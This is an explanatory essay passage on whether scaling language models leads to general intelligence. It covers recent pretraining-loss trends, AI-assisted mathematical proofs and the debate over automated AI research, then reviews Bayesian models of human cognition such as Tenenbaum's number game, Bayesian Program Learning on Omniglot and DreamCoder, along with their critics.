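According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These increases seem small compared with the change in what the models can do, which makes it hard to infer a model's abilities from its loss.

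The fall has recently sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the power law, the fall should have slowed slightly.

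Some of this may be OpenAI catching up. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens during the period, and it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but does not rule it out.

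Anthropic published its own loss figures on December 4, 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on them, gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a fall of about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, the loss fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview to 0.225 for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times the earlier rate. Anthropic tests on different text, so the levels can't be compared with OpenAI's, and seven months is a short period. But these figures show nothing like a sevenfold acceleration. Catching up probably explains a good part of OpenAI's jump, and the loss is still falling at both companies.

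### Gains outside pretraining

Much of the recent progress doesn't appear in the pretraining loss at all. 机器之心 also gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

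GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length before answering, predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight models (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

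Pretraining, too, improves through better algorithms and data as well as more computation. Jared Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. In the formula from 2020, an improved algorithm or a better collection of text lowers C₀, and halving C₀ has the same effect as doubling the computation. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), loss remains useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the number of operations is no longer a good indicator of a model's ability.

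Data seems to matter more than model design, at least at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model uses, so the ratio may be different at frontier scale.

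All this makes the bitter lesson look a little too simple, because people have kept adding useful ideas. But most of these ideas are the kind Sutton recommends, which help a general method learn more from the same computation. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource", since laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A sceptic can fairly say that "scaling" now covers so many changes that no failure could count against it. The supporter's best answer is a specific claim that general intelligence can be reached with large neural networks that first learn to predict data and then learn from rewards. That claim would fail if progress stopped until someone replaced one of those parts, which has not happened.

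### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that artificial general intelligence already exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They take general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either. They also don't require a system to think like a human or to surpass people.

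Much of the comment answers objections:

- To the objection that language models are parrots that rearrange their training data, they reply that the models solve new problems.
- Others say that the models have no internal picture of how the world works. Chen and colleagues reply that a model can say what would happen differently if someone dropped a glass or a pillow on a tiled floor, and that a world model needs to do no more than support such predictions.
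- A body is unnecessary, in their view. If aliens contacted us only by radio, we would not deny their intelligence because we had never seen them move.
- A system that acts only when someone asks it to may lack independence, but that is different from lacking intelligence.
- Language models need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues separate how efficiently a system acquires an ability from whether it has the ability.
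- Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and systematic biases.

The replies about bodies and independence are convincing, since both objections would rule out beings that almost everyone would call intelligent. The reply about learning is weaker, because learning a new skill is itself a cognitive ability, and Morris and colleagues include it among the tasks a general system has to do. If a system learns unfamiliar things much less well than a person does, its abilities are less broad than a person's, however it acquired its other skills. The comparison with human error also needs error rates, because a colleague who is wrong once a month is much more reliable than one who is wrong every hour, though both are fallible.

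The charge of parroting is the easiest of the six to test. Open problems in mathematics are a good test because they have no known answer to copy.

### New mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all of the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

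On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general form of it, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the theorem's statement and its proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

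Claude did this through months of repeated, expert-guided work with Alpöge, according to a *Quanta* article described in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and people are still trying to understand it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with help from three AI systems, but the guide relies on thirteen intermediate statements whose proofs he has not yet written out in ordinary mathematics.

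AI did a larger share of the work in two other results from November. One was a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary one. *The Quantum Insider* reported that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has also checked this proof, and Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, wrote that human experts have gone through and understood it.

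The other result is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, such as the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a group, given the cost of each possible cable. Since 1995 computer scientists have had a method whose expected running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables, but it relies on random choices. For decades nobody knew whether a method without randomness could be as fast. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on November 23, 2026, and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified the result, simplified it and made it clearer.

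OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives a better idea of how often a model fails than famous successes do. The company had posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases. The rest are mostly general proofs. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary use by a ChatGPT subscriber on the top plan.

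These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat answers in their training data. The claim that they only recombine known ideas is harder to refute because it is vague. Every proof, including Alpöge's and those by human mathematicians, combines earlier results. If recombining known ideas can settle the Riemann hypothesis, then saying that a model only recombines them doesn't imply much of a limit on what it can do.

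People still chose the problems, and an expert guided the search in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. People also wrote the literature that the models learned from and built the library of formal mathematics on which Alpöge's proof depends. The results are therefore evidence about models working within a well-developed human science, though none of this makes the new ideas human.

### Where answers are hard to check

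Mathematics is unusually well suited to current methods because a program can check a formal proof exactly. This gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward and lets a system make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. OpenAI's model failed on nine problems out of ten, but this mattered little because the failures could be discarded. The same success rate would be unacceptable in a doctor, who could not disregard the patients they got wrong.

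Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show how far the same training improves judgement where nobody can score the answer quickly, such as deciding which research question is worth a decade of work or whether a grieving patient needs treatment. Supporters expect the skills to carry over. They can point to the pretraining results, since the model that began solving open problems at a loss of about 0.76 reached that loss by getting better at predicting text in general. This suggests that skills may transfer, but the same models also had a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

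AI research is itself a checkable subject, and one with special importance for this dispute. A computer can measure pretraining loss, so an AI system can propose a change to the training method, test it and keep it if the loss falls. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

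Supporters therefore only need to show that current methods can produce a good AI researcher, which could then find whatever those methods still lacked for general intelligence. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that further training alone is enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

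The evidence so far supports a weaker conclusion. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, 虎嗅网 reports. METR estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thinks AI's help with research is probably an important reason, but it can't rule out others. An experiment in AI research also costs far more than checking a proof, because someone has to train a model to see whether the idea works. A machine can measure whether the loss has fallen, but if general intelligence needs something that neither the loss nor existing tests detect, an automated researcher would first have to notice that it was missing.

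## The case for probabilistic models of the mind

A two-year-old who has seen a few hairbrushes can usually apply the word "hairbrush" correctly to new ones. People learn from much less data than language models do, and a group of cognitive scientists has built a research programme to explain how. They think people come to each new example with hypotheses about how the world works and a sense of which ones are likely. If they are right, a machine that learns as broadly as a person would need something similar.

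*How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) organises the programme around three questions: how abstract knowledge guides learning from sparse data, what form that knowledge takes, and how people acquire it. It proposes that the knowledge guides learning through Bayes' rule, that it takes the form of structures such as trees, graphs and programs, and that people acquire it through Bayes' rule applied at a higher level. The fullest account is *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2024), a 648-page textbook by Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and Joshua Tenenbaum.

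### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h once some data d have come in:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before the learner sees the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data d if h is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability that the learner should give to h after seeing the data. Dividing by the sum over every hypothesis h′ under consideration makes the posteriors add up to 1.

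Tenenbaum and colleagues compare three explanations for a person's cough: a cold, lung disease and heartburn. Colds and lung disease have a high likelihood because they make people cough, which heartburn doesn't. Colds and heartburn have a high prior because they are common, while lung disease is rare. Only a cold has both a high likelihood and a high prior, which is why it comes to mind first.

With two hypotheses, the sum cancels, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

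### The number game

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* used a guessing game to test whether people generalise in this way. A computer program accepts only some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, picked at random, and judges which other numbers the program would accept.

Take two hypotheses. "Even numbers" has 50 members, and "powers of two" has six: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Suppose the player starts out thinking "even" ten times as likely, because it is a more familiar kind of rule. The first example is 16, which fits both. But a random even number is 16 only one time in 50, while a random power of two is 16 one time in six. The odds for "even" become

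10 × (1/50) / (1/6) = 1.2

After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the same ratio has come in four times:

10 × (6/50)⁴ ≈ 0.0021

That is about 480 to 1 in favour of "powers of two".

| Examples seen | Odds |
|---|---|
| none | 10 to 1 for "even" |
| 16 | 1.2 to 1 for "even" |
| 16, 8 | 6.9 to 1 for "powers of two" |
| 16, 8, 2 | 58 to 1 for "powers of two" |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 482 to 1 for "powers of two" |

Tenenbaum calls the cause of this the size principle. If n examples come at random from a concept h with |h| members, then

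P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

as long as they all belong to h, and zero otherwise. Smaller hypotheses therefore gain on larger ones, and they gain exponentially as examples accumulate. None of the four numbers rules out "even". It would just be a suspicious coincidence for four random even numbers all to be powers of two.

The prior still matters. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members, so after the four examples its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about five, times that of "powers of two". Only a low prior keeps its posterior probability below that of "powers of two". People find the rule absurd, and the model has to include that judgment from the start.

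The probability that a new number belongs is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that contain it. With only these two hypotheses, the number 10 has a 55% chance of belonging after the player sees 16, and a 0.2% chance after all four examples. Generalisation is vague at first and becomes sharper with more examples, though the rule for updating stays the same.

People behave much like this. Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate 30 test numbers after seeing various examples. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9, and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples.

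Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses, a few of them mathematical properties and the rest intervals such as "16 to 23". It accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that kept the size principle but used only the single best-fitting hypothesis. The ratings came from only eight people, but Tenenbaum found the same pattern when he taught people invented words. People who hear "blicket" applied to three dalmatians take it to mean dalmatians, but they take it to mean dogs if the three are of different breeds.

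### Explaining what thought is for before explaining how it works

*Probabilistic models of cognition* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2010) relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind solves, the procedure it uses, and the brain tissue that carries the procedure out. The researchers begin with the problem, find the ideal solution, which Bayes' rule describes, and then look for procedures that approximate it. This approach does not assume that people add up 5,083 terms in their heads. Tenenbaum and colleagues limit their claim to the quick, unconscious inferences that evolution has had time to shape, since people who have to work with explicit probabilities often get them badly wrong.

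Researchers who model the mind with neural networks usually start from simple units and see what behaviour emerges. Griffiths and colleagues object that this commits them in advance to storing knowledge in one form, as numerical weights. Researchers who use Bayesian models can try any form and compare how well each one predicts what people do. When people hear that horses, cows and dolphins share some property and have to guess whether all mammals have it, a family tree of species predicts their answers better than a map on which similar animals lie close together. When they have to guess whether an artefact found near Houston, Durham and Orlando will turn up near other American cities, a map does better than a tree.

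One argument that Griffiths and colleagues made against neural networks was fair in 2010 but does not apply to today's language models. They wrote that a neural network "cannot easily reconfigure itself through linguistic input", whereas a child who thinks dolphins are fish can revise many beliefs at once on hearing that they are mammals.

### Learning the prior

A theory that explains learning by prior knowledge also has to explain where that knowledge came from. The programme does this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which have hypotheses at several levels. The higher levels supply the priors for the lower ones, and the learner infers the hypotheses at every level from the same data.

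Tenenbaum and colleagues give a medical example. A learner has patient records, each with 16 yes-or-no entries. Six of the entries are diseases and ten are symptoms, but the learner doesn't know which are which, or even that there are two kinds. The learner must work out which entries cause which. About 10⁴⁶ causal networks are possible. If the learner knows that some entries are diseases, the others are symptoms, and causes run only from diseases to symptoms, about 10²³ remain. If the learner also knows which entries are diseases and which are symptoms, there are only 6 × 10 = 60 possible links, each present or absent, which leaves 2⁶⁰ networks, or about 10¹⁸.

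A model that considered only individual links inferred some false ones from 80 patients, and needed a very large number, such as 1,000, to recover the true network perfectly. A model with an extra level, which could also learn that entries fall into groups, recovered the network almost perfectly from 80. After only 20 patients, it had identified the two groups and the direction of the links, although it was still uncertain which diseases caused which symptoms.

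A model can learn faster despite having more to learn, because every link in the network is evidence about the general pattern, whereas a particular link shows up only in patients who have that disease. Tenenbaum and colleagues call this "the blessing of abstraction". They think it may explain how children can have general ideas so early without being born with them.

The same method can find which kind of structure best fits a set of data. Charles Kemp and Tenenbaum gave one program simple rules for growing trees, lines, rings and other structures, and then gave it data. It arranged animals in a tree, US Supreme Court judges on a line from the political left to the right, and colours in a ring.

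### Programs, physics and psychology

Trees and graphs can't express everything a person knows. Probabilistic programs, which make random choices as they run, can express more. A simple one might choose randomly between one pen stroke and two, then pick a random direction for each stroke. Running the program produces a drawing, and inference works backwards from a drawing to the choices that probably produced it.

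Researchers have used such programs to model intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects behave. *Probabilistic models of physical reasoning* (Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, 2024) covers this work for the textbook. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, the model runs a rough physics simulation many times, shifting the blocks slightly each time to account for imprecise eyesight. If the tower falls in 80 of 100 runs, the model estimates an 80% chance that it will fall. The same simulation can also estimate which way the blocks will fall, or what would happen if one of them were heavier. A classifier trained only to label towers "stable" or "unstable" couldn't do either.

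Intuitive psychology works similarly, with a model of other people in place of the physics:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The likelihood comes from assuming that people act fairly efficiently to get what they want. A woman who walks past one café to reach another farther away probably prefers the farther one, because she would have little reason to walk the extra distance if she liked both equally.

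In 2011, Tenenbaum and colleagues acknowledged that this was far from a full account of common sense. Expressing everything in an intuitive theory seems to require a complete programming language, and they wrote that it was "not at all clear" how to constrain learning when a hypothesis can be any program.

### Learning a character from one example

The programme's best-known experiment limits the programs to one small subject, handwriting. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), collected 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, and recorded the pen movements as well as the finished images. They called the collection Omniglot. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a program for drawing it:

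1. It chooses how many strokes the character has and how many smaller movements make up each stroke.
2. It picks the movements from a library of common ones, with each choice depending on the one before.
3. It decides where each stroke begins, which may be at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or independently of it.
4. To produce one particular drawing, it runs the program with small random variations in movement and position, then turns the pen's path into ink.

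If ψ is the program for the character, θ one act of drawing it, and I the resulting image, then for M drawings

P(ψ, θ₁ … θ_M, I₁ … I_M) = P(ψ) × Π P(θₘ | ψ) × P(Iₘ | θₘ)

The product has one factor for each drawing. The model learned its library and probabilities from 964 characters in 30 alphabets. The researchers then tested it on alphabets outside those 30.

In the main test, people and machines saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 characters from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. BPL inferred several programs that might have drawn the first image, fitted them to each of the 20 candidates, and chose the candidate they explained best. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, while 40 people recruited online were wrong 4.5% of the time. A convolutional network, the same general type as CheXNet, was wrong 13.5%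 of the time, and a network designed for comparing pairs of images was wrong 8.0% of the time.

Lake and colleagues also removed parts of BPL to see which mattered. The error rate rose to 11.0% when they disrupted what the model had learned from earlier characters about how drawings of one character vary, and to 14.0% when they let it use only one stroke.

Recognition was one of five tasks. In another, BPL drew new examples of a character it had seen once, and judges tried to tell its drawings from people's. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They did no better than chance when BPL and people invented new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet. When the judges could watch the characters being drawn, they identified the machine 59% of the time, so the order and direction of its strokes resembled people's, but not perfectly.

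The "human-level" claim needs qualification. The people answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so they could probably have done better than a 4.5% error rate. BPL also had a lot of help. Its designers built in what a pen is and how strokes join, and it learned from recorded pen movements. Lake and colleagues would consider this help fair, because they argue that people also know how characters are produced. But the experiment only shows how much such knowledge helps a machine that already has it, and leaves open how a machine could acquire it.

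### How neural networks have done since

Omniglot became popular with neural-network researchers, who made the task easier in several ways. Many tested on characters from different alphabets, which look less alike than characters from the same one. Many also rotated the training characters by quarter turns and counted each rotation as a new character, which quadrupled the number of training characters.

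In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) tested a leading method, the prototypical network, on the original task. Its error rate was 13.7%, compared with 4.0% on the popular version. The lowest error rate they found for a neural model on the original task was 7.3%. They also complained that almost everyone had worked on recognition and that no new model had attempted all five tasks together.

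Two years later, the network in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) beat both people and BPL. It compares two images part by part, using the attention mechanism found in language models, and had an error rate of 2.5% without any rotated characters. It made no errors when it could see a whole batch of 20 test images and assume that each showed a different character, which makes the task easier.

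BPL's advantage is clearer with less background training. Most people know one or two alphabets, so Lake and colleagues also trained models on five alphabets instead of 30.

| Learner | Errors with 30 alphabets | Errors with 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |

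Polis and Ilin got the last figure down to 4.9% by adding rotated characters, so a crude way of multiplying the data gave most of the benefit of BPL's built-in knowledge of pens. Their model did much worse when given pen strokes instead of images, with 14.5% errors on 30 alphabets, because its design was not suited to using the better information in the strokes.

In *OmniPrint* (2022), Sun, Tu and Guyon offered a harder replacement for Omniglot because recent methods were almost perfect at the usual versions. Progress on drawing was slower. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) tested diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, on drawing a new variation of something after seeing one example. They came closer to people than earlier networks did, but people relied on fewer and more localised features. Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues improved such models in *Latent Representation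 Matters* (2024) and judged the gap with people "almost closed". Their main training set had 275,000 drawings, 500 in each of 550 categories, which is more than a child needs.

There is also evidence that models need less prior experience than the cognitive scientists claim. Lake and colleagues hold that people never learn from scratch and that a model needs experience with related concepts. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) presents a model that has no background training but does well at drawing and, by its makers' account, is good, "albeit not excellent", at recognition.

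In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed two general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of Omniglot characters and asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. Both were right about 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On photographs rotated by quarter turns, they scored 99.5% and 92.7% respectively. The models seem to have relied on recognising what a picture shows, which doesn't help with an unfamiliar letter. Newer models have replaced both, and the task differs from the 2015 one, so the result can't go in the table above. It does suggest that a broadly capable model isn't automatically good at judging simple shapes.

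Neural networks have caught up with BPL on the recognition task that made it famous, and have nearly caught up on drawing, but usually with much more data. The claim that has held up best is the modest one that a model with the right built-in structure needs far fewer examples.

### What a humanlike machine would need

Lake and Tenenbaum, with two colleagues, turned these ideas into a general proposal for AI. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, contrast two views of intelligence. In one, learning means finding patterns that predict a label or a reward. In the other, it means building models of the world, which a person can then use to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They think human intelligence is mainly the second kind, and list what it takes:

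- Intuitive physics. Infants already expect objects to persist, to be solid and to move in plausible ways.
- Intuitive psychology. Infants also understand that other people have goals and beliefs.
- Causal models, which represent how the data came about.
- Compositionality, the ability to build new ideas out of old parts, as BPL builds characters out of strokes.
- Learning to learn, so that experience with earlier tasks speeds up later ones.
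- Fast responses. Planning with a detailed model is slow, so people combine it with quick habits, and neural networks might supply these.

The article's main example besides handwriting is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a well-known neural network from Google DeepMind, played for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 96%, but still needed far more experience than a person does. Two of the article's authors watched two minutes of expert play online and then matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes.

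People can also change their goal in a game immediately, whereas the DQN would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues give the examples of playing Frostbite for the lowest possible score, or beating a friend by only a little so as not to embarrass them.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since the person had years of experience with other games and with the world, while the network began with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people never start from scratch and machines shouldn't either.

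This reply makes the article a weaker argument against today's methods than it once was. A pretrained language model starts a new game after training on text about igloos, polar bears and thousands of other games, and a user can tell it to lose on purpose. It may still need more practice than a person, but researchers would have to measure that, because they can't infer it from the DQN's 924 hours.

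Lake and colleagues were also open to neural networks. They expected future networks to have intuitive physics and the other ingredients they listed, either built in or learned. They wrote that their article had little bearing on AI that doesn't try to imitate human thought, an approach they called "perfectly reasonable". They argued that the human way of thinking is a promising route to humanlike abilities because it is the only one known to have worked, but they did not claim that it is the only possible route.

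### Learning a library of programs

BPL's designers chose its basic parts, such as strokes and the ways of joining them. The system in *DreamCoder* (2020) invents some of its own. It starts with a small programming language and a set of tasks, each consisting of examples of what a program should do, and goes through a cycle that its makers compare to waking and sleeping:

1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks.
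2. In one phase of "sleep", it looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions and adds them to its library as new commands.
3. In another phase, it makes up random programs from the library and trains a neural network to guess, from what a program does, which commands it contains. The network then guides the next search.

A larger library makes hard programs shorter. Suppose the language has 20 commands and a task needs a program ten commands long. A blind search then has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations to try. If DreamCoder has learned a new command that replaces eight of the ten, the program is only three commands long, and with 21 commands there are 21³ = 9,261 combinations. This is another form of the blessing of abstraction, and it works only if the tasks share parts.

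Researchers applied DreamCoder to eight kinds of problem, including editing lists, drawing pictures and building towers of blocks. People can read the commands it learns, which is rarely true of a neural network's weights. But the researchers still supplied the starting language and a suitable set of tasks for each kind of problem, so no single system learned to handle all eight, although the learning method was the same.

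### Too many hypotheses, or too few

Critics have long objected that Bayesian inference is intractable. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of numbers between 1 and 100, far too many to weigh one by one. Griffiths and colleagues reply that describing the ideal answer doesn't imply that the mind calculates it exactly. Engineers often use Monte Carlo methods, which draw a limited sample of hypotheses, favoring the more probable ones, and use it to approximate the whole set. Minds might do something like this, and a few samples are often enough for a decent decision.

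Approximation doesn't completely remove the difficulty. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that even approximate Bayesian inference is intractable in general, and that Bayesian theorists therefore have to explain why the problems people solve are easier than the general case. That demand is reasonable, though the result is open to the same kind of reply as van Rooij's later theorem about machine learning. Slow inference is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to build a machine. Tenenbaum and colleagues conceded in 2011 that sampling in their richer models was "very slow".

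Tenenbaum avoided the difficulty in the number game by considering only 5,083 hypotheses, which he chose using his knowledge, partly from earlier studies, of which groups of numbers people find natural. A critic can make the opposite complaint, that he put the answer in by hand. Perfors (2012) replies that every learner, human or machine, has a built-in hypothesis space in the same sense. Bayesian modellers just state theirs explicitly, whereas a neural network's is the set of functions its weights can express.

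This is logically right, but it understates a practical difference. A large network's hypothesis space covers a vast range of subjects, and nobody had to think about numbers, animals or handwriting to define it. A list of 5,083 number concepts took expert judgement to write and is useless for any other subject. Program-learning systems do better, because a short list of commands can generate endless hypotheses, but they then face the search problem again.

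### Priors chosen to fit

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love accused many Bayesian modellers of explaining behaviour as the ideal solution to a problem without measuring the environment in which the problem supposedly arises or studying the mechanism that solves it. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that modellers who can choose the prior, the likelihood and the penalties for different mistakes can make nearly any behaviour look ideal, and that they seldom check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian model fits equally well.

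In the number game, some prior will fit whatever a person says after one example. A player who starts with odds of 10 to 1 for "even" over "powers of two" still slightly favours "even" after seeing 16. Tenenbaum's model gave all mathematical properties the same prior, and with equal priors the odds after 16 are 8.3 to 1 for "powers of two". Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version, gives "powers of two" a probability of 0.16 at that point and "even numbers" 0.02, with "powers of four" ahead of both at 0.33.

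The choice of prior matters less as examples accumulate. Four examples multiply the odds of "powers of two" over "even" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, whatever the prior. To keep favouring "even" after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, a player would have to start with odds above 4,800 to 1 in its favour. The shift from vague to sharp generalisation therefore tests the size principle, because no reasonable prior could produce or hide that shift. Tenenbaum also used the same two adjustable numbers on every trial.

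The size principle applies only if the examples are drawn from the concept itself. If someone instead picks numbers at random from 1 to 100 and reports whether each belongs, the four examples are equally probable under both hypotheses, and the odds stay at 10 to 1. The principle therefore predicts that, whatever the prior, learners will generalise more narrowly when the examples come from the concept. Griffiths and colleagues report that preschoolers and even infants do, a finding that standard neural-network models of the time didn't easily explain.

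Another reply is to measure the prior separately. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a man would live, given his present age, or how much a film would earn in total, given its takings so far. They took the priors from real statistics on lifespans and box-office earnings, and for most questions the typical answer was close to the Bayesian one. Michael Mozer and colleagues showed that the average answers would look much the same if each person remembered only about two cases. Bowers and Davis count this against the theory. A Bayesian can answer that remembering a couple of cases is a form of sampling. That may be true, but if every shortcut counts as approximate Bayes, the theory risks ruling nothing out.

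Bowers and Davis are right about the Bayesian framework, because Bayes' rule on its own predicts almost nothing about people. Their criticism applies less to the framework's better models. A model with a fixed prior, tested on several kinds of trial, can make wrong predictions, and the two simplified versions of Tenenbaum's model did.

### Scale

The most damaging objection to these models as a route to general intelligence is that they have stayed confined to narrow domains. BPL can learn a letter from one example but can't read a word, and neither the number-game model nor the physics simulator works outside its own domain. In 2010, Griffiths and colleagues pointed out that structured statistical models had come to dominate natural language processing. Large neural networks have since displaced them, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

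Progress has been slow partly because of the trade-off between having too many hypotheses and too few. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of concept-learning systems, describes how a language designed for one class of concepts makes the search manageable but gives up generality. People somehow have both a manageable search and generality. Some supporters blame the slow progress on a lack of industry money, but more money wouldn't by itself remove the trade-off.

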